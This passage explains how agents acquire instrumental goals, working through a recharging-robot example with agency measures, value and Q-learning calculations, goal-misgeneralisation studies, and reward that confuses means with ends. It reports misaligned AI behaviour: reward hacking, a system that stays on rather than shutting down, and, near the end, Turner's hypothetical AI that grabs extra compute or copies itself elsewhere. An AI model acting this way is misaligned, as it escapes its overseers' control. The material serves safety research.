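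The words "in order to maximise" are harder to defend. No network ever had access to the fitness function, so none could have chosen homing as a means to a higher score. Homing was a means to a higher score only in the sense that selection over 240 generations favoured networks that scored higher because they homed. The phrase "created by the agent itself" could suggest that the robot worked out that it needed charge and planned its return, but the evidence doesn't support that.

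Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests a more modest description of the robot. He noted that a thermostat's control mechanism, if connected to other sensors and outputs, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its connection to the world is too limited for its states to be about heat in any rich sense. Likewise, if we connected Khepera's battery input to a gauge of how cool the robot is and put a cold plate under the lamp, the same 102 numbers would make the robot go to cool itself. The network depends on more features of its surroundings than a thermostat does, since it needs a lamp in the right corner and walls at the right distance, but nothing in it is specifically about electricity.

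### Agents and devices, worked on the charger

Several researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, started from Dennett's physical and intentional stances. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe directly by how its inputs map to its outputs. An agent is one that we describe by a function it optimises in some environment. Either description gives a probability for the behaviour we actually observe. Let M_d be the average of that probability over all the devices we consider, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average for agents. If we begin undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

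P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The charger gives a case small enough to work by hand. Look only at moments when the battery reads low, and let the robot either go to the charger or carry on driving. Allow one kind of device, which goes to the charger at low readings with some fixed probability that we don't know. Allow two agents, equally likely beforehand, one with driving credit as its final goal and the other with a full battery. Each usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes errs, at a rate we don't know either. Orseau and colleagues treat every rate as equally likely. An agent that takes its best action k times out of T then gets probability

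1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of T. With two options, the device gets the same expression, with k as the number of times it went to the charger.

Suppose the robot goes to the charger on ten ordinary occasions out of ten. Both goals recommend going, so the ten trips have a probability of 1/11 under each agent hypothesis and also under the device hypothesis. The probability that the robot is an agent therefore stays at exactly one half, split equally between the two goals, and a thousand more ordinary trips wouldn't change it. According to Orseau and colleagues, the thermostat is just as evenly balanced between device and agent, because "if too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

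If the cable is connected for ten more occasions and the robot can tell, a robot pursuing driving credit should now stay away from the charger, while one pursuing a full battery should still go. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to choose 10 occasions from 20, so a description that gets half of the 20 occasions wrong is almost ruled out.

| What the robot does on the cable | Device | Agent, full battery as final goal | Agent, driving credit as final goal |
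|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Goes to the charger all ten times | 67% | 33% | about 2 in a million |
| Keeps driving all ten times | about 1 in 92,000 | about 1 in 185,000 | over 99.99% |

So the measure can separate an instrumental goal from a final one, but only with evidence from a situation where the two lead to different actions. The formula has no separate term for instrumental goals. Going to the charger is just the best action for earning driving credit when charge matters. The table also shows that the measure can't separate the reflex from the battery-lover if the robot keeps going to the charger. The odds between them stay at two to one, which only reflects how we divided the initial probabilities. Moving the charger would give us more evidence for telling them apart.

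In an everyday example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant must decide whether she likes vegetables or wants to be healthy. The paper argues that the usual methods for inferring goals from choices cannot tell these apart, and that an assistant that mistakes the means for the end can produce very bad outcomes in some environments.

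The 99.99 per cent probability of agency for the planner depends on our assumption that the device can respond only to the battery reading. If the device can also respond to whether the cable is attached, it needs just two habits: go when the battery is low and the cable is not attached, and stay when the battery is low and the cable is attached. Its probability for the 20 choices then becomes 1/11 × 1/11, and the same robot behaviour gives a probability of agency of only about 74 per cent.

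The choice of devices matters even more in the general version. If we allow every possible program as a device, some of them contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program needs to run. Everything could then start to look like an agent, so they propose handicapping agents to compensate.

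Under their approach, a trained network can count as an agent even if it does not plan ahead. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, contains a network that picks moves reactively, without searching. A list of that network's weights is long and arbitrary, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Khepera's network seems a weaker candidate because its returns to the charger can be described briefly either as a mechanism or as the pursuit of a goal.

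### Causes, predictions and reasons

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) identifies agents through causal experiments instead of a record of behaviour. Its diagrams include ordinary variables, such as where the robot goes, and "mechanism" variables, which represent how each ordinary variable depends on the others. Roughly, an agent is a part of the system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. One algorithm uses the results of interventions to draw a diagram of the mechanisms, and another uses that diagram to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

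To apply the experiment to the charger, we would change what the black patch does and see whether the policy changes. The planner would change its policy, but a single Khepera network would not. The evolved policy did change, however, when Floreano moved the lamp and restarted evolution. Whether we find an agent therefore depends on whether we consider one robot alone or the robots together with the process that breeds them.

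MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, objected that the algorithm can find an agent in a diagram with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same diagram without them. They instead treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For a possible goal, their method considers hypothetical agents whose preference for actions that better serve the goal ranges from slight to absolute, and selects the agent that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is how much better that agent predicts the behaviour than blind guessing does.

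With two options at the charger, a goal can score at most one bit per choice. On ordinary trips, driving credit and a full battery both score one bit. If charge is useless on half the occasions and the robot stays away from the charger on those, driving credit still scores one bit but a full battery scores zero. The fixed rule also scores one bit on ordinary trips, because this method compares each goal only with guessing and not with a rival device. Orseau's comparison therefore seems better for telling a reflex from a goal.

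*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) comes closest to defining an instrumental goal directly. On its account, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it a reason to choose its policy. The test is whether some other policy would serve the agent just as well if the outcome were guaranteed. If the planner were guaranteed a full battery, it could do at least as well without visiting the charger, so it was going there for the charge. The trips also wear down its tyres, but if that wear were guaranteed, the planner would have no reason to stay away from the charger, so the wear is a side effect.

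To separate means from ends, we can similarly ask whether the robot would still have a reason to charge if it were guaranteed the driving credit whatever it did. If not, charge is instrumental, and if so, charge is at least partly a final goal. Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent would do under a guarantee it can recognise, so we again need the useless-charge test, with its practical difficulties.

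### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Some recent work doubts that any such measure can be objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every system with inputs and outputs can count as goal-directed, even a rock that "wants" to roll downhill, unless we add a principle for ruling out silly goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and expects that a system can be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It proposes studying how such behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents instead.

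The fall from 99.99 to 74 per cent supports part of this, because it came from our choice of devices. But whether the robot keeps visiting the charger once it is on the cable does not depend on anyone's choice of devices, and observing that behaviour is more useful than the label for predicting what a robot will do. Agreed definitions are still some way off. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things mathematicians have yet to supply.

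Another response, taken in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, is to combine tests of behaviour with attempts to read, from a network's internal activity, how it represents its surroundings and which steps it is about to take. The researchers then judge the agent's actions against both the facts and its own representation of the situation. This could distinguish a robot that drives to the wrong corner because its internal map puts the charger there from one that drives there because it follows the light. Their trips would look identical, but correcting the map would be enough for the first robot to find the charger, while the second has no map to correct.

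## How reward for a task makes recharging worthwhile

The Lausanne robot developed its habit of recharging through selection among thousands of networks. In reinforcement learning, a single robot can learn the same habit during its lifetime from task rewards alone. A model with only two battery levels is enough to show why recharging increases the robot's total reward and how the robot can learn it by trial and error.

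### The recycling robot

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, describe a mobile robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they reduce its situation to two states, high charge and low charge. In either state the robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. On low charge it can also go back to its base and recharge. (They leave this option out on high charge, where it would always be foolish.)

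The robot earns a reward of 1 for each can it collects. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, on average, but drains the battery. If the robot starts a search on high charge, the battery may end up low but never runs flat. A search that starts on low charge may run it flat, and the robot then receives −3 because someone has to rescue and recharge it. Recharging at the base earns 0.

That zero follows Sutton and Barto's general rule that reward should specify what we want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that instead gets +100 for connecting to its charger and 0 for everything else. That robot should learn to recharge too, but its behaviour needs no explanation because recharging is its task.

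The penalty of 3 for a flat battery makes the recycling robot a less clean example, because it comes close to an instruction to keep the battery charged. In a starker variant, the robot cannot wait for cans, nobody rescues it, and a flat battery carries no penalty but shuts it down permanently.

| Charge | Action | Chance | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 1/2 | 1 | High charge |
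| High | Search | 1/2 | 1 | Low charge |
| Low | Search | 1/2 | 1 | Low charge |
| Low | Search | 1/2 | 0 | The robot's life ends |
| Low | Recharge | 1 | 0 | High charge |

When its charge is low, the robot earns half a can on average by searching and nothing by recharging. If it maximized only its next reward, it would therefore always search.

### What a full battery is worth

To take later rewards into account, we need to decide how much they count. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If the robot receives rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, its return is

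R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can collected now counts as 1, a can one step later as 0.9, and a can ten steps later as about 0.35. Because of this discounting, collecting one can per step adds up to a finite total, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, even if the work never ends. We can also read γ as the chance that the work continues for another step. A γ of 0.9 would then mean that the office has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling the project at every step.

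The value of a state is the average return the robot would get from there onwards by following its policy. By the Bellman equation, this equals the average reward for the next step plus γ times the average value of the next state. Once the robot's life has ended, it collects no more reward, so the end state has value 0.

Let H be the value of high charge and L the value of low charge. From high charge the robot always searches, so

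H = 1 + γ(½H + ½L).

Suppose that its policy is to recharge whenever the battery is low. That earns nothing now and leads to high charge one step later, so L = γH. With γ = 0.9 this gives

H = 1 + 0.45H + 0.45 × 0.9H = 1 + 0.855H,

so H = 1/0.145, or about 6.90, and L = 0.9 × 6.90, or about 6.21.

Now suppose that it always searches on low charge instead. Half the time it gets a can and is still on low charge, and half the time everything is over:

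L = ½(1 + 0.9L) = 0.5 + 0.45L,

so L = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. High charge is then worth only about 2.56, because it so often leads to low charge.

Risking one search on low charge and recharging from then on is worth ½(1 + 0.9 × 6.21), or about 3.29, which is better than 0.91 but well short of 6.21. So recharging on low charge is the best policy in this model. The whole 6.21 comes from cans that the robot will collect later, since recharging itself earns no reward.

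The result holds even if low-battery searches usually succeed. If they succeeded with probability s instead of one half, a single risky search would be worth s(1 + 0.9 × 6.21), or 6.59s, which exceeds 6.21 only when s is above about 0.94.

It does depend on γ. Leaving γ as a letter in the same equations gives L = 2γ/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)) for recharging and L = 1/(2 − γ) for always searching. The two are equal when

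γ² − 5γ + 2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.438. Above that, recharging wins.

| Discount factor γ | Low charge, if the robot recharges | Low charge, if it always searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 6.21 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 66.2 | 0.99 |

As γ approaches 1, the middle column grows without limit, while the right-hand column hardly changes because a robot that always searches on low charge soon runs out of power and earns no more reward. Designers commonly use discount factors of 0.9 or 0.99, far above the point where recharging becomes worthwhile.

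### Learning it one step at a time

We needed the table of chances to work all this out, and the robot doesn't have that table. It can manage without it by a method called Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved would find the best policy under certain conditions. The robot stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of how good each action a is in each state s. After every step it adjusts one of these estimates. If it took action a in state s, received reward r and ended up in state s′, then

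new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × highest Q in s′].

The part in square brackets is the target. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves towards it. With η = ½, the new estimate is halfway between the old one and the target.

The variant needs only three estimates, for searching on high charge, searching on low charge and recharging on low charge. All three start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = ½. The following run is one of many possible. The robot's first life ends at step 4, and it starts again on high charge, keeping its estimates.

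| Step | Charge and action | Result | Target | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, search | Can, still high | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | High, search | Can, now low | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Low, search | Can, still low | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Low, search | Life ends | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | High, search | Can, now low | 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 6 | Low, recharge | No can, now high | 0 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 | 0.44 |
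| 7 | High, search | Can, now low | 1 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 8 | Low, recharge | No can, now high | 0 + 0.9 × 1.19 = 1.07 | 0.76 |

At step 6 the robot happens to try the charger. It receives no reward, but its estimate for recharging rises from 0 to 0.44 because recharging leads to a state where it already has a high estimate for searching. After this single visit, recharging has a higher estimate than searching on low charge. At step 7 the estimate for searching on high charge also rises, because the low battery that may follow now has a higher estimated value. If the robot keeps trying every action and gradually lowers its learning rate, the estimates approach 6.90 for searching on high charge, 6.21 for recharging and 3.29 for searching on low charge.

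The robot learns to recharge without ever predicting that its battery will run flat or recording which trips to the charger led to which cans. Each update uses the charge level before and after one step, the reward for that step and the stored estimates. Watkins and Dayan stress that the learner doesn't need to build a map of its world. Once learning has settled, the robot on low charge compares two stored numbers and takes the action with the larger one. These numbers are called cached values because the agent uses them without working out again why the action is good.

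Watkins and Dayan's proof guarantees convergence only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state forever, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and each pair of state and action has its own stored estimate. A large neural network doesn't store its estimates separately, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The small example shows why it matters to keep trying every action. Suppose that from step 3 onwards the robot always took the action with the higher estimate. On low charge, its estimate is now 0.50 for searching and still exactly 0 for recharging. Each fatal search halves the estimate for searching but never brings it to 0, so the robot would keep searching on low charge and never find out what the charger does.

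### When the robot doesn't learn to recharge

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with drones. Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, trained simulated drones to fly over every part of a target area too large for one battery charge. A drone earned a reward of 0.01 for each new map cell it covered and lost 0.02 on every step, including steps on the charger. A full charge lasted 100 steps and took up to 50 steps to restore, so a drone could lose as much reward during a complete recharge as it earned by covering 100 new cells.

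The researchers tested several "masks", filters that stop a drone from choosing certain actions, and trained three drones with each. For this comparison, they ended a run and took away 5 points whenever a drone broke a rule, for example by flying into a forbidden zone or running its battery flat in the air. Without a mask, one drone learned to fly out, cover what it could on a single charge and never come back. The other two learned to stay on the ground. Both habits are far from the best policy, but a drone that has learned either one gets little experience of anything better.

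We can't attribute this failure to the charger alone, because the unmasked drones also had to learn which actions were possible and which zones to avoid. The drones whose mask removed both problems are a better test, because they only had to learn to return to the charger in time. By the end of training they completed 90 to 95 per cent of their missions, each of which needed several charges, and crashed in the rest. So drones can learn to recharge in a fairly complicated task even when charging itself only reduces their reward, although here the penalty for a flat battery helped.

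Theile and colleagues built their main drones differently. Their strictest mask forbids any move that would leave a drone without enough charge to reach a landing zone. Those drones never ran flat, but only because of this rule, much as with the Hopkins Beast. They still had to learn how to fit charging stops into their route, and they needed about 17 per cent fewer steps than a simple hand-written method on maps they had trained on. Some got stuck in a loop, taking off, landing, recharging by one step and taking off again without covering anything new. The researchers reduced this by giving each drone a fading record of where it had been.

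A robot may also have no reason to recharge, even if it explores thoroughly. One such case, described earlier, is when γ is so low that the robot gives up a good future for half a can now.

Recharging also has no advantage if rescue carries no penalty. In the original recycling robot, running flat puts the robot back on high charge one step later, just as recharging does, so only the penalty makes it worse. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the original model exactly for a range of settings. In one, γ was 0.9, a search on high charge left the battery high with probability 0.3, and a search on low charge avoided running flat with probability 0.6. Recharging was the better choice only if the penalty for a rescue was more than about 0.67, or two-thirds of the reward for a can. With a smaller penalty, the robot did best to keep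 searching until it needed rescue.

The same thing happens in the starker variant if we add immediate rescue with no penalty. On low charge, searching is then worth 7.25 and recharging about 6.98. This kind of rescue removes the incentive to recharge at every discount factor below 1, because the robot gets a fresh battery either way and might find a can first. A robot trained in an office where staff always rescued it promptly might never learn to recharge itself.

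If every training episode ends before the battery can run low, charging can't raise the robot's reward. In the Lausanne experiment, the first charge ran out after 50 steps, so recharging would have earned the robot nothing if every life had ended then. A longer limit has much less effect. A recycling robot that knows how many steps remain should search on low charge at the last step, since a full battery is then useless. But with two steps left, recharging is already worth 0.9, compared with 0.73 for searching.

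The way the training process treats an episode's time limit also matters. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a limit that is part of the task from one that only serves to restart training. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards. When the limit was part of the task and the robot knew how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forwards at the end and fall. When the limit only served to restart training, they had the training process add the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued. A robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

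In an extreme case, each of the recycling robot's training episodes lasts a single step and starts with the battery high or low at random, so no episode contains a visit to the charger followed by a can. If the training process assumes that no reward can follow the cut-off, the estimate for recharging stays at 0 and the robot learns to search. If it adds the estimated value of the next state, the robot learns to recharge just as before, because the Q-learning formula uses only one step at a time. Watkins and Dayan note that their proof doesn't require one step to begin where the last one ended. Short training episodes therefore don't guarantee that a robot will act as if it had a short future.

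Finally, recharging stops being worthwhile if each step of the robot's life carries a large enough penalty. Sutton and Barto set an exercise to prove that adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best policy if the task continues forever. In the variant it does, because the robot can die. Suppose we subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every step, including a fatal one. When the charge is low, recharging remains the better choice until the penalty reaches about 0.65 of a can per step. Above that, searching is better, partly because the robot may find a can and partly because running flat ends the penalties.

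Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. Such an agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, but takes one as soon as it can if they are always negative, because death counts as zero. Theile and colleagues saw a similar effect in their drones. A drone that hasn't yet learned its task loses 0.02 points at every step, which adds up to 2 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but 20 points with γ = 0.999, while it loses only 5 points by crashing. As the researchers raised the discount factor during training, crashing became the best option for drones that could still crash. A longer horizon therefore encourages self-maintenance only if future rewards outweigh future penalties.

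### Changing the task

In the starker variant, the size of the reward doesn't change which action is best. If each can earned 1,000 instead of 1, recharging on low charge would be worth about 6,207 and always searching about 909. Every value grows by the same factor, so the order of the actions and the threshold of 0.438 for γ stay the same. The equations also contain nothing specific to cans. A robot that polished floors or delivered letters would learn to recharge at the same moments, as long as the work used charge in the same way and earned a steady reward.

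Scaling the task reward matters in the original model because the penalty for a rescue is fixed at 3 points. With Farsang and Szegletes's settings, recharging is best while that penalty is more than about two-thirds of the reward for a can. If we raise the reward above about 4.5 and leave the penalty alone, the penalty falls below that threshold and the robot should risk a flat battery, so more valuable work would make it less careful. In the starker variant, a robot that runs flat loses the work itself, so its loss grows with the value of the work.

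Some tasks, such as waiting for cans, don't reward recharging. Standing still uses no charge in this model, so a robot with a low battery can wait forever. If it receives w cans per step, waiting forever is worth w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w. Farsang and Szegletes found that once waiting brought in about 0.55 cans per step, the robot did better to keep waiting with a low battery than to recharge and go searching. If waiting were the robot's only job, recharging would only make it lose one step's reward.

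Or suppose the robot has one last letter to deliver and no work after that. The battery is low but has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the trip, so setting off at once is worth 0.95. Recharging first guarantees delivery but delays it by one step, so it is worth 0.9. The robot should go now, even though its battery may run out on the way.

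## How a means can outlast its purpose

The recycling robot learned to recharge because a flat battery would have ended its work. Suppose someone connects it to a power cable after training, so its battery can never run flat. Will it still visit the charger?

If the gauge now always shows a full battery, the robot will stop visiting the charger, because it only ever charged when the reading was low. This doesn't mean it has noticed the cable, since its stored estimates haven't changed and it would go straight back to the charger if the gauge began to fall again. The useless-charge test described earlier is more revealing. In that test, the cable supplies the power, but the gauge still falls and the charger still restores the reading.

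### A stored value that nothing corrects

While the robot is on the cable, it always collects a can when it searches with a low reading, and we can assume that the reading then stays low until the robot visits the charger. With a discount factor of 0.9, searching forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going to the charger first earns nothing for one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A planner whose model includes the cable can calculate these values and stop charging.

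At a low reading, the trained robot goes to the charger because its cached value is still higher for recharging (6.21) than for searching (3.29).

Letting the robot continue to learn may not help. Suppose it always takes the action with the higher estimate. When the reading is low, it charges, gets no can, and the reading rises. When the reading is high, it searches, gets a can, and half the time the reading drops. The same things happened before anyone connected the cable, so the estimates already fit them and don't change on average. The robot spends a third of its time on the charger and loses a third of the cans it could have collected, but it can't learn this because it never searches when the reading is low.

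To lose the habit, the robot would have to search on a low reading and survive. Each such search now moves the estimate for searching towards 1 + 0.9 × 6.21 = 6.59. With a learning rate of one half, and if the other estimates don't change, the habit ends after four tries.

| Searches tried on a low reading | Estimate for searching | Estimate for recharging | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 6.21 | Recharge |
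| 1 | 4.94 | 6.21 | Recharge |
| 2 | 5.76 | 6.21 | Recharge |
| 3 | 6.17 | 6.21 | Recharge |
| 4 | 6.38 | 6.21 | Search |

With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 216 tries. If the robot also tried a search on only one low reading in a hundred, it would make more than 20,000 needless trips to the charger first. If its engineers switched learning off once the robot was at work, the habit would last as long as the robot did.

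### The same test on rats

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran a test of this kind on rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how the aversion was created. The rats ate the food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill.

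Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing. The rats pressed less if they had an aversion to the food they had worked for. A cached value for pressing would not have changed, because the illness had never followed a lever press. The rats must have used some knowledge of which food the lever produced.

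Rats don't always pass this test. After much longer training, rats in later experiments kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. The longer training had made the behaviour more habitual, which is worth remembering when someone suggests that more training will get rid of a useless means. (During that training, of course, the food was still good.)

Balleine and colleagues also tested rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Some rats had the injection straight after their only session with sugar water, and others had it six hours later, too late to cause an aversion. In a test the next day with no sugar water, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness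 performed the first action less as well. Balleine and colleagues concluded that different processes control actions close to the reward and actions further from it.

This is only an analogy for robots, but it suggests that asking whether a whole agent acts from habit or from a plan may be too simple. An early step towards a goal can persist after a change has already weakened the last step. Recharging is an early step, since the robot deals with the cans afterwards.

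### Keys without chests

The recycling robot kept charging because its experience on the cable never contradicted its estimates. A trained agent can also keep using a means even in situations it can see are different from training. This is one form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what training was meant to instil.

The classic example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although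 it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were just a display of the keys it was already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it had more chances to do so than to open chests. They said that other descriptions of what it had learned might also fit.

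In another experiment, which bears more directly on cached values, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, much as the recycling robot's table does. The critic gave the end of the level a high value whether or not a coin was there. It valued the position just before the end wall most, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. So the agent's behaviour didn't quite follow the stored values.

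A shield is more like a battery than a key is, because it keeps the agent going. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection but earned nothing for doing so. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were always present, could learn a goal that included shields and still do well in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

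How often training must include situations in which the means is useless has varied from game to game. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game and varied the share of training levels with more keys than chests. Most levels had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept overvaluing keys until the second kind made up about 10 per cent of the levels. In a simpler maze, where a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, 1 per cent was enough.

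They also proved a theorem that explains why rare exposure may not work. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the means conflicts with pursuing the goal in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the means loses at most 1 on each of these levels and does as well as possible on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, this agent can score well enough to count as fully trained. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, only that the average score isn't enough to rule it out.

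The recycling robot can lose very little by charging when it doesn't need to. Suppose it spends 1 per cent of its training on the cable. It collects two cans every three steps off the cable, and needless charging means it collects a third of a can fewer per step while on the cable. Averaged over all of training, it loses about half of one per cent of its cans, which is easy to miss in a noisy task.

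Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried concentrating training on levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that it scores far below the best possible. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so it gets more practice on those. When the researchers computed the best possible scores exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked in every game, even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal that the agent had learned the wrong goal. But when that version had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The agent rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so its past results gave little evidence that it could do better.

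### When the reward itself mixes up means and ends

In the cases so far, the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. A reward that gives even slight credit for the means can do more damage, because the agent then keeps pursuing the means no matter how well it learns.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* demonstrates this with three states, which we can picture as those of a parcel robot. The robot waits at the depot for work, which arrives at each step with a small probability ε. When work arrives, the robot moves to the charger and receives a reward of −1. From there it can make the delivery, which earns a large reward M and returns it to the depot, or stay on the charger and receive −1 again.

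If ε = 1/98 and M = 100, the robot on average waits 98 steps, charges for one and delivers for one. A round therefore takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best the robot can do. The worst it can do is stay on the charger forever, at −1 per step.

Now suppose that the designers give the charger a reward of 5 instead of −1, as encouragement. Staying there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns only (100 + 5)/100 = 1.05 per step. The robot should therefore stay on the charger forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the designers' real standard. A charger reward of just over 1 would have the same effect.

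Five may look like an obvious mistake, so the paper defines a degree of mixing. The value of a state here means how much more reward the robot will collect if it starts there than if it starts at the depot, after subtracting the average income for the steps in between. The charger leads in two steps to −1 + 100 = 99, while average income over two steps is 1.98, so its value is 97.02. The delivery state's value is 100 − 0.99 = 99.01. A designer who mixes up means and ends uses the reward

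(1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of mixing, between 0 and 1.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charger | −1 | 97.02 | 1.94 |
| Delivery | 100 | 99.01 | 99.97 |

With 3 per cent mixing, staying on the charger earns 1.94 per step and a full round only 1.02. Staying becomes the better choice at about 2 per cent. The paper proves that for any degree of mixing, however slight, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses the safe bounds M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. For 3 per cent, these would require M above 10,000, but the example shows that much smaller rewards can be enough.

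Training may produce this mistake without designers making it by hand. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to their choices. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but someone who sees a robot reach the charger may prefer that clip because a delivery is likely to follow. The paper proves that if people choose between single steps in this way, and there is enough data, the fitted reward equals the value, apart from a constant. The mixing is then complete, and the robot in the parcel example would stay on the charger even if a delivery were worth little more than 1.

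A means has outlasted its purpose in practice, though only in a video game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also considers a system whose designers ultimately want it to shut down. If the reward counts progress towards shutting down, the system may do best by staying on and collecting that reward indefinitely.

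The result depends heavily on the robot's surroundings. The parcel robot can make deliveries only rarely but can stay on the charger indefinitely. The recycling robot finds cans on most steps, so if it earned a bonus x for every step on the charger, staying there would be better only if x exceeded (2 + x)/3. The bonus would have to be worth more than a whole can, which is too much to count as a slight mix-up. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and by the paper's own account its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real rewards.

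*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy. The method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of where it ends, rather than by the rewards alone, and it estimates rewards and values separately. The charger could then get a high value and a low reward, as it should. How well this works will depend on whether people really choose this way.

### Whether reinforcement makes power an end in itself

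Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, extended this worry from particular means to power in general. In 2024 he argued that training may lead AI agents to want power for its own sake, in addition to any use they have for it. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce and generalise the behaviour that gets tasks done reliably.
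3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions over and over.
6. The circuits strengthened in this way will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concluded that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can, though in a shorter version he claimed only a decent chance of this. His mildest example is an agent that reserves a bit more computing time than it needs, and his most extreme is one that copies itself to another machine in case something happens to the original.

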